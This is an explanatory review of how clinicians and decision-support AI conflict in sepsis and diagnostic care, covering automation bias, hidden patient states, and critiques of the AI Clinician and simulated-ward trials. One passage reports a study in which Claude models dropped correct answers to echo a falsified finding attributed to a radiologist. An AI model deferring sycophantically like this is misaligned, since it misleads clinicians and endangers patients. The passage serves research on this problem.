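A clinician who makes her own diagnosis first can still change it after seeing the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first without AI and then with it. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and they switched to the AI's in 395 of those. The new diagnosis was correct in 379 of the 395. Across the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after receiving AI support, but changed 46 correct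 diagnoses to incorrect ones.

These counts also give a range for how often the clinicians accepted wrong advice. They accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI 16 times. They rejected one at least 33 times, because in 33 disagreements they kept or chose a different diagnosis that turned out to be correct. In another 71 rejections their final diagnosis was wrong, and the AI may have been right or wrong. They therefore accepted between 13% and 33% of the wrong advice that contradicted them. That is somewhat lower than the estimates from Pakistan, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to recording the clinician's judgement first. The range also leaves out every case in which the clinician had already made the same mistake as the AI, which that step does not prevent.

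The software must not see the clinician's recorded judgement before it produces its own. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The strongest model abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding appeared in the conversation as a radiologist's opinion, but only one when the same finding came from an image-analysis tool. The experiment used only 20 images and delivered the finding in two different ways, so it doesn't prove that the word "radiologist" made the difference. But it suggests that when a clinician types her diagnosis into a chat, the model may repeat it and so appear to confirm it.

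The main drawback is the extra time, because the clinician must work through every case in full, including the many in which the software would have been right. Committing herself in writing may also make her more reluctant to accept good advice. In the ear study, when clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, only a third of their final diagnoses were correct.

### Using separate data

A separate source of data reduces the errors that come from a shared cause. Suppose the clinician in the beta-factor example also takes a cuff reading, which lets her catch 80% of the false monitor readings. She now accepts 40 of the 200 unsafe recommendations caused by false readings and still accepts 30 of the other 300. In total, she accepts 70 of the 500 unsafe recommendations (14%), down from 230 (46%).

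This works only if someone compares the two sources. On Flight 302, the first officer's instruments differed from the captain's, but the crew got no alert that the sensors disagreed. Jafarli and Al-Douri note that the alert was an optional feature the airline had not bought.

Separate data also does little to reduce automation bias if the clinician sees the recommendation and stops checking. It requires extra measurements, and because cuffs have their own errors, it will create some conflicts in which the software was right.

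### Warnings, second opinions and withheld advice

A simpler approach is to remind the clinician that the software can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells with an AI's help. On the images where the AI misled people, participants who had been told nothing about its accuracy made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those told it was "80% correct" and 13% for those told it was "20% wrong", although the two statements mean the same thing. The warning didn't appear to affect performance when the AI was right. It might become less effective over months of daily use because of alert fatigue.

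In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. The design partly resembles that of the earlier trial in Pakistan, but here both groups received the errors. One group also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a case-specific warning, a traffic light for each recommendation based on the average rating from three other language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

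The gain is worthwhile, but the trial tested the two prompts together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The overall score across the six cases could also improve even if some physicians rejected sound advice because of a mistaken red light. The traffic light also adds a source of dependence. If the other models learned from much the same text as ChatGPT, they may share its errors, and a green light would then make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The traffic light also requires running three more models for every case.

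Another option is for the software to withhold recommendations that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues found that withholding wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, against 31% without AI. This contradicts the assumption, which developers often use to estimate the benefit of withholding, that clinicians will then decide as they would without any AI. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message "defers to you" was not an opinion, yet some may have taken it to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some of the wrong ones and withhold more of the right ones.

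Extra confirmation steps can even increase dependence if they make it harder to disagree. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, report that a confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's suggestions by 23%. Their psychologists were simulated, and one of the simulation's rules turns a hesitant override into an acceptance, so the result is not evidence about how real clinicians behave. It does illustrate a choice hospitals face about when software should ask clinicians for a reason. If it asks only when they override a recommendation, accepting is easier even when the recommendation is unsafe. Asking in both cases removes that advantage but adds work every time the recommendation is correct.

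## The assumption that the patient's state can be observed

An STPA analyst can refer to a patient's true pressure without knowing its value, but the clinician and the software have to choose a dose for a particular patient using only measurements. Many systems that recommend treatment nevertheless use a mathematical model that treats those measurements as the patient's state. In such a model, a conflict between the clinician and the software looks like a mistake by one of them, even though often neither has made one.

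### Known states and hidden states

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker knows the state at every step. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each transition. The model assumes that once the current state is known, the patient's earlier history does not help predict what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

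In a partially observable Markov decision process, the true state is hidden. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, add a set of possible observations and the probability Ω(o | s) of observing o when the true state is s. The decision-maker works with a belief, which gives each possible state a probability, and updates it after every action and observation:

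new belief in s′ ∝ Ω(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s)

The sum over all the states the patient might have been in gives the predicted probability of each state after the last action. Multiplying by Ω then gives more weight to the states that best explain the new observation. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the beliefs so that they add up to 1.

If the patient's state is fully observed, a clinician and software with the same goal and the same model of treatment can choose different actions only if those actions are equally good or one choice is a mistake. If the state is hidden, the two may have different observations, and each choice can be correct given the observations behind it. Measuring can also be worthwhile when the state is hidden. For example, re-levelling a transducer may be the best next action, though it would waste time if the pressure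 were already known.

### Bayes' rule in the noradrenaline case

Suppose that when the monitor shows 55 mmHg, there is a 10% chance that the reading is false and the true pressure is 75. A cuff reading near 75 has a probability of 0.80 if the monitor is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 patients with a monitor reading of 55, they give:

| | Cuff near 75 | Other cuff reading | Total |
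|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor wrong, true pressure 75 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Monitor right, true pressure 55 | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The clinician has seen a cuff reading of 75, so her patient is one of the 125 in the first column. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the monitor is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.080 / 0.125 = 64%

The software has no cuff reading, so its probability stays at 10%. Each figure is right for the data behind it. If the software received the cuff reading, it would also calculate 64%.

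Software that recommends a higher dose for all 1,000 patients is right 90% of the time, but only 36% of the time among the 125 patients where the cuff contradicts it. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't show who is right in a conflict. If the clinician always lowers the dose in those 125 cases, she is wrong in 45 of them, even though she has reasoned perfectly. A hospital that reviewed those 45 cases could easily blame her.

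Her 64% also depends heavily on the assumptions. On a ward where only 2% of such monitor readings are false, the same cuff reading would raise her probability to 25%. If cuffs read near 75 in 20% of patients whose pressure is really 55, her probability would be 31%. The second case is realistic, because Zamith and colleagues cite a study in which cuffs read too high in patients with low pressure.

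Even at 64%, lowering the dose isn't necessarily right. If lowering it for a patient at 55 does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as raising it for a patient at 75, raising it is the better choice. But she doesn't have to choose under this uncertainty, because she can re-level the transducer first.

### How the AI Clinician represents a patient

The AI Clinician dates from 2018, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to derive doses of fluids and vasopressors from intensive-care records. They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the database from the beta-blocker study, and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. The method has five steps:

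1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, and summarise 48 variables for each.
2. Sort the summaries into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a state.
3. Sort the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another.
5. Award 100 points if the patient survives and deduct 100 if he dies, then calculate the policy with the highest expected score.

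The team recognised that the records capture only part of a patient's condition and that a partially observable model would suit the problem, but they used an ordinary Markov decision process as an approximation.

The variables cover the patient's background and earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and treatment. They don't include the transducer's height, so a false reading of 55 would move the noradrenaline patient towards a group of patients whose pressure really was low. The treatment data have gaps too. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a recorded action may be an order that nobody has yet carried out.

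Averaging over four-hour steps hides rapid changes. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 75 for three hours and 50 for one, and the clinician responds to the drop with a vasopressor. The average is about 69, which is above target, so the model's data show a vasopressor given at a normal pressure. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, warn that the model could learn from such steps to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal pressure.

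Grouping doses into levels also loses information. The AI Clinician puts vasopressor doses from 0.08 to 0.22 micrograms per kg per minute in one level, so if the clinician in the noradrenaline case cuts the dose from 0.20 to 0.10, the model records no change. Sun and Tang set the boundary at 0.20, so her cut counts as a change, but the software's recommended increase from 0.20 to 0.30 doesn't.

Because the model uses only the current state, it can also fail to distinguish a patient whose pressure is falling through 62 from one who is recovering through 62. Later systems use the patient's history. The method in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) uses all of it, and Sun and Tang train a neural network to condense earlier measurements and treatments into a single summary, which they then use interchangeably with the true state. Treating the two as equivalent is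 still an assumption, because a badly placed transducer gives false readings no matter how many are recorded. The sudden drop when someone lowered the bed might be a clue, but only if the time steps are short enough to show it.

### The dispute over the learned policy

The original team estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 points and that of the clinicians' actual treatment at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Nobody had treated a patient on the system's advice. The team based the estimate on old records, using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

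For each step, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that clinicians would choose it. Multiplying these ratios gives the patient's weight. The team assumed that the AI policy takes its own recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. If that 1% is spread evenly, one step where the clinician chose differently makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal. The estimate therefore comes mostly from patients whose clinicians did what the software would have recommended, and it provides very little information about conflicts.

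Jeter and colleagues objected that a policy could improve its score simply by differing from clinicians in difficult cases, where patients often die despite good care. They pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. They also rebuilt the method with hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. The rebuilt system recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below 65 for much of a 15-hour period.

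Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that scoring the no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score could not come from the same bias, because the system recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They also objected that the rebuilt system was a different model and that a single patient proves little. That patient's clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours, probably for reasons not recorded in the data.

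The reply is convincing about the rebuilt system and shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold drugs, but it doesn't make the score good evidence about conflicts. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, whichever was right. They also report that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, the software recommended something clinicians seldom did, so there was little experience to learn from.

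In a simulation, the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the clinicians' usual treatment, so the simulation didn't test what would happen if clinicians followed the AI instead.

Komorowski and colleagues conceded that a four-hour time step is "quite coarse", but most later studies kept it. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall when training used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour. However, Sun and Tang also scored their policies by weighted importance sampling. An 80-hour record has 80 one-hour steps but only 20 four-hour ones, so shorter steps give a patient's weight more chances to shrink.

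The AI Clinician's developers called it a proof of concept that was far from ready to direct treatment, so its results are best read as an early demonstration of the method.

### The treatment not given

A better sensor could reveal the patient's true pressure, but it could not show how he would have done on the other dose. If the clinician orders 0.10 and the patient recovers, he might also have recovered on 0.30. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the complexity of sepsis makes treatment's influence on an individual's outcome "largely unknowable".

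A hospital might try to get around this by comparing patients whose clinicians followed the software with patients whose clinicians overrode it. Here is an invented example in which clinicians mostly override the software for complicated patients:

| Deaths | Clinician followed | Clinician overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated patients | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Complicated patients | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
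| All patients | 26 of 200 (13%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Mortality is lower after an override in both groups but nearly twice as high overall. If the record doesn't show which patients were complicated, the hospital sees only the last row and may conclude that overrides are dangerous.

The same problem affects one of the AI Clinician's original results, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Clinicians may have matched the software most often for patients who were easy to treat. The comparison also averaged the dose differences over each patient's stay, so, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

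### The reason for an override

Suppose the clinician treating the thousand patients in the Bayes example lowers the dose for the 125 with a cuff reading near 75 and raises it for the other 875, and that patients do well when their dose changes in the right direction. The record contains the monitor reading, the dose and the outcome, but omits the cuff reading, which was her reason for choosing the dose.

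Software that learned from this record would estimate that lowering the dose at a reading of 55 succeeds 64% of the time and raising it succeeds about 98% of the time. Both estimates are too high because the clinician chose each patient's treatment using information the software never received. If all 1,000 patients were treated the same way, lowering would succeed 10% of the time and raising 90%. In this example the software would still rank raising above lowering, but it would greatly overestimate how safe lowering is.

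Clinicians can also look reckless when the data omit the reasons for their actions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the safety of the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They acknowledge that information absent from the data may explain some actions they classed as unsafe. For example, a patient with a brain injury may need an unusually high blood pressure.

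Advice that a clinician considers dangerous may be safe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked physicians in a simulated ward whether they would stop a recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If a hospital's clinicians stopped recommendations at the same rates and 5% of the recommendations were unsafe, only about 13% of those they stopped would be unsafe.

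### Whether silence means agreement

If the log shows no override, the clinician may have reached the same decision herself, changed her mind, clicked without reading, or not yet acted. Zhao notes that clinicians can accept, modify, delay or ignore advice, and a log with two categories can't distinguish all of these.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians that gives an idea of how much such a log would miss. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians without advice chose the same treatment in 8.0%. So roughly 30% of the apparent acceptances would probably have happened without the advice.

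The advice may have influenced some of the apparent rejections. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring treatment, at most one step away in fluids or vasopressor, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a log would record many of these decisions as overrides even though the physicians had adapted the advice.

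If clinicians record a dose before they see the advice, as in the workflow that Jia and colleagues propose, a hospital can calculate a measure of influence that Festor and colleagues use in their simulation:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If the clinician starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.20, the influence is 0.5. If her initial dose already equals the recommendation, the denominator is zero, so the measure is undefined. An ordinary log would not distinguish these cases of prior agreement from cases in which she changed her dose to match the recommendation. The three doses don't show whether the agreed dose was correct.

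### What hospitals and developers can do

If a hospital asks clinicians why they override the software, as the slides on the VA's alerts recommend, the answers need to be specific. "Clinical judgement" helps little because it doesn't identify what the software missed, as "cuff reading 75 at 10:40" does. A short menu could let clinicians indicate whether they had different data, were using a different target, saw the risks differently or were following the patient's wishes. Each reason needs a different remedy, such as connecting the cuff to the software or correcting an outdated target. Clinicians in a hurry will sometimes pick whichever reason is quickest, so the hospital should check a sample against the patients' notes. Zhao also recommends recording how the software presented its advice and how long the clinician took to respond.

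The software should show the readings behind its recommendation, how old each one is, and which measurements are missing. Otherwise the clinician can't tell whether it has already used her cuff reading. Suppose it has, and it reports a 64% chance that the monitor is wrong. If she applies the same reading again, she will count it twice and arrive at 97%.

Developers can also build the uncertainty into the recommendation. Software that assumes a 10% chance of a false reading can compare raising the dose now with re-leveling the transducer before deciding. This requires an estimate of how often the ward's readings are false, which patient records alone are unlikely to provide. A hospital could make that estimate by checking transducer heights at random times.

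Developers and hospitals can agree in advance on states in which the software must give no advice. These could include a large gap between cuff and arterial line readings, a missing level check, or a type of patient who hardly appears in the training data. Zhao warns against representing absolute clinical exclusions only as large penalties in the reward, because the software may still recommend an excluded action if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. A separate rule blocks the recommendation regardless of those gains.

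In the invented example, suppose every patient has a cuff reading, and when that reading is near 75 the software gives no advice until someone has re-levelled the transducer. This would block 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but the other 20 would still reach the clinician. It would also delay 45 correct recommendations for patients whose pressure really is low. If the software controls the pump, the designers must also decide what the pump does during the delay. It could hold the present dose and sound an alarm, but this is safe only if someone comes quickly.

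## Tests of unsafe advice in sepsis care

Nobody can say exactly which dose a patient with sepsis needs, but most specialists would refuse to give certain extreme doses. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of York used such doses to assess the AI Clinician in 2022. The Imperial group then tested whether physicians in a simulated ward would stop such extreme doses.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

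The 2022 assessment by Festor and colleagues follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for deriving a machine learning model's safety requirements from the hazards of the setting where it will be used. The AI Clinician recommends fluids and vasopressors, and a patient can get too much or too little of either. Clinical experts defined these four hazards, and the team applied the definitions to 984,269 recorded decisions from the MIMIC-III database.

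| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Fluid withheld | Mean pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
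| Too much fluid | Mean pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, but the database contained no better measure.

The four definitions cover only gross errors. The recommendation of 0.30 in the noradrenaline case meets none of them, even though it would give the patient too much of the drug.

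Clinicians are also unlikely to have endangered more than half of their patients with very low blood pressure. The researchers trained a model to predict from patients' data when clinicians would leave low pressure untreated. Clinicians tended to do so in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). They may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some patients were probably also dying, and their clinicians had stopped active treatment. The researchers tried to exclude such patients but expect that they missed some.

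### What retraining changed

Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of the total. For the same recorded moments, the AI Clinician recommended 20,079 unsafe ones, about 6% fewer. It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards across a range of pressure thresholds. For withheld fluid, which had only 661 decisions at risk, the difference could be due to chance.

The published total for clinicians may be wrong. The four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than that total. The difference could be due to decisions that meet two definitions or to a mistyped digit.

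The team then retrained the AI Clinician. The original reward depended only on survival, while the new one also deducted 30 points whenever the recorded decision met one of the four definitions. The team chose this penalty by trial and error. The retrained version made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than clinicians and 6% fewer than the original. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because the penalty discouraged leaving low blood pressure untreated.

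Most of the unsafe recommendations remained, which supports Zhao's warning against relying on penalties alone. A rule that blocked them all would also have blocked the few that had a good clinical reason.

Festor and colleagues report that retraining reduced the policy's performance only slightly, with its estimated value falling from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. These scores deserve little weight. If the scale ends at 100, as in the original work, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survives, which is not believable for sepsis in intensive care.

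The comparison on past records shows that the software can learn to avoid a hazard that experts have defined. But the team used the training data to test the retrained version on the same four hazards it had learned to avoid. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the software handles other hazards, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. The team also did not compare how patients fared after safe and unsafe decisions.

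The most important omission for a study of conflicts is how much the two sets of unsafe decisions overlap. Clinicians would be likely to accept the software's 20,079 unsafe decisions if these fell mostly at moments when clinicians also decided unsafely, but would have a good chance of catching them if they fell at other moments. The totals are compatible with either pattern, and no clinician in the database saw a recommendation from the software.

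### A ward round with a mannequin

In the study published in February 2025, Festor and colleagues showed recommendations to 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulation suite. The room held a patient mannequin with a pulse and breath sounds, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a screen for the AI. A member of the research team played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers.

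Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician examined the mannequin, read the chart, and prescribed a fluid rate and a noradrenaline dose for the next hour. They also said whether they would want a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were already senior. The screen then showed the AI's doses with four explanations, and the physician could revise the prescription.

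The last question is whether the physician would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses. The answer shows whether the physician considers the advice dangerous or merely disagrees with it.

No AI produced the doses. The researchers wrote them so that every physician would face the same advice, and told the physicians that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. An earlier report of the experiment by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, lists all of them:

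| Patient | Safe fluid (ml an hour) | Safe noradrenaline (micrograms per kg per minute) | Unsafe fluid | Unsafe noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, pneumonia, just admitted | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman of 84, urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman of 42, eight days in intensive care with Covid | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man of 63, perforated colon | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
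| Woman of 33, infected heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
| Man of 29, severe soft-tissue infection | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

The last patient's case involves the same kind of conflict as the one that began with noradrenaline at 0.20. He is on 0.14, and his dose is rising. The safe recommendation is to raise it to 0.19, while the unsafe one is to nearly stop the drug and give him a large amount of fluid instead.

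Most of the unsafe doses differ from the safe ones by much more than the two disputed doses in the noradrenaline case, 0.10 and 0.30, differ from each other. The researchers chose extreme doses because it is hard to show that a moderately different dose harms a patient. They acknowledge that physicians may stop such doses more often than unsafe advice in general.

### How often physicians stopped the advice

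Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials. The stopping rates given earlier were 83% for unsafe recommendations (confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% for safe ones (21% to 37%). About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have reached the patient if nobody else had intervened.

The study's summary gives a more favourable figure: 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, against 29% for safe ones. The 92% also includes physicians who would not have stopped the recommendation but wanted a second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice, but none took part in the study.

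The 92% and 29% figures also aren't comparable, because only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians wanted a second opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. Including these would raise the figure for safe advice from 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how much the 29% and 36% overlap.

How often physicians wanted a second opinion depended on the quality of the advice. They wanted one in 40% of trials before they saw the screen and in 57% after an unsafe recommendation. Those with less than five years in intensive care asked far more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). A junior who is the only doctor on the ward at night would lose much of the protection a second opinion offers.

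Unsafe advice could also influence a physician who would have stopped it. She may refuse a noradrenaline dose of 0.75 and still order more than she would have without seeing it. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of all trials. Their noradrenaline dose changed by 0.08 on average after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The change was larger partly because the unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had planned. The study found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice on the measure of influence described earlier.

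### Explanations on the screen

One of the four explanations gave the AI's estimate of how much better its recommendation was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the risk of death. A third listed the five most influential facts about the patient, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most affected the recommendation. Designers hope such details help physicians notice when advice is wrong.

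Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to examine where the physicians looked. The glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians, who fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe trials and 704 times in safe ones. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe trials and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

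The 2025 report concludes that explanations did not get more attention when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few physicians to detect a difference in attention, so this conclusion is too firm. Every physician also saw all four explanations with every recommendation. Without a group that saw none, the study can't show whether explanations made physicians more or less likely to stop unsafe advice.

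Two other findings should still worry designers who rely on explanations. The physicians did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice, so they apparently recognised an extreme dose without searching for its cause. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness also did not match how much they had looked at it, so a hospital that chose explanations using a satisfaction survey could easily pick ones its clinicians ignore.

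### What the nurse changed

The nurse was present in every trial, so the study can't compare physicians with and without a nurse. It instead tested whether the nurse could change a physician's decision. In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to do this after the physician had decided whether to stop the recommendation.

If the physician wanted to stop the unsafe dose, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients, asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and raised the legal risk of overriding the AI. If the physician wanted to allow the dose, the nurse argued against it, asking, for example, how they could know that the AI had seen a patient like this one.

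Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation but then accepted it. With so few physicians, the true share who would change their minds could be from about 1% to 18%.

No physician changed to a safer decision after hearing the nurse's doubts. If physicians let through 17% of the recommendations here, as they did in the unsafe trials overall, the nurse gave six or seven of them good reasons to reconsider. That is a small number, and a stranger reading a script is less persuasive than a trusted colleague. But the result does not support the idea that a bedside nurse's doubts would lead a physician to notice a missed error.

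*How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, the conference version of the work, presents the experiment as a way to assess the safety of clinicians and AI as a team. It concludes that the clinical team would stop most unsafe suggestions, which it describes as potentially hallucinatory, like the errors of language models. The method is useful for assessing such teams, but the results don't carry over to language models. Language models' errors are often plausible, while the unsafe suggestions in this experiment were doses that most specialists would find alarming. In the Pakistani trial of planted diagnostic errors, physicians appear to have failed in roughly 40% of the flawed cases, compared with 17% in this experiment.

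### Unsafe in whose judgement

The researchers could not look up the correct dose for their six patients, because intensive care has no agreed standard for sepsis. Physicians who assessed the same mannequin from the same chart prescribed very different amounts. Among the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, a physician's fluid rate on a typical trial differed from the group's average by 217 ml an hour. For the woman with Covid, the safe and unsafe recommendations differ by only 50 ml of fluid an hour, so the unsafe one is unsafe because of the noradrenaline.

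Festor and colleagues therefore chose unsafe doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and had intensive-care specialists who were not in the experiment check them. "Unsafe" in this study means that those specialists judged the dose unsafe. Their judgement is good evidence when the dose is 0.75 and the patient needs about a tenth of that, but weaker evidence when the disputed doses are closer together.

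A panel of specialists will also inevitably disagree with some recommendations from any system meant to improve on usual care. Software that always recommended what specialists would do anyway could save them time but could not give patients better doses. To do better, it has to differ from them for some patients, and at first they can't tell an improvement from a mistake. Festor and colleagues use the term "mysterious oracle dilemma" for a system that is better on average but sometimes wrong, with no indication of which recommendations are wrong.

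Suppose a panel would call 100 of a system's recommendations unsafe, and that 80 of these would harm the patient while 20 would be better than usual care. If physicians cannot tell the two groups apart and stop 83% of the recommendations, they prevent about 66 harmful doses and block about 17 good ones. Researchers who used the panel's judgments to score the experiment would count all 83 stops as successes.

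The panel can also make the opposite error and approve a harmful habit. In a possible example from the 2022 assessment, clinicians commonly give large volumes of fluid to patients who produce little urine, although this may harm them and may not help their kidneys. A panel that shared this habit would call a recommendation to give that much fluid safe, and the physicians in the experiment would agree.

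Only patient outcomes could settle such cases, but a trial that gave patients doses most specialists consider dangerous would be unethical, so panels will probably remain the standard for extreme doses. Developers who want to show that a system improves on usual care need a different kind of study, starting with dose differences small enough that clinicians would accept either dose.

### A treatment next to the recommended one

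Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases for their October 2026 study of indirect influences. They wrote up six real patients from the MIMIC-IV database whose conditions pointed towards different treatments. Some had heart or liver disease as well as sepsis. The 228 American physicians each reviewed four to six of these cases on a website and chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors for each patient.

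Five specialists had rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's advice. They differed by more than three points on 28 of the 88 options and had to agree on a score for those through discussion. Each patient had between one and four top-rated options, which Sivaraman and colleagues call optimal.

This study used a real AI, which found 100 similar past patients, calculated the death rate for each treatment they had received, and favoured the treatment with the lowest rate. The sample screen shows a recommendation to "stop IV fluids and wean all vasopressors". Clinicians usually do that for patients who are recovering, which would make the treatment look safer than it is for someone still in shock.

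In a test on the records of 6,928 other patients, the AI scored 2.97 points higher than their clinicians (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale where survival counts for 15 and death for minus 15. For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the AI scored 2.98 points lower than the clinicians, although the interval ran from 6.24 points lower to 1.38 points higher. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would have missed the AI's lower score for the patients with whom clinicians most need help.

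The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and left it out for one patient, chosen at random.

| Advice shown | Physicians' optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

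Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), so the study doesn't show that the AI improved care. Physicians who received advice did much better than the advice itself.

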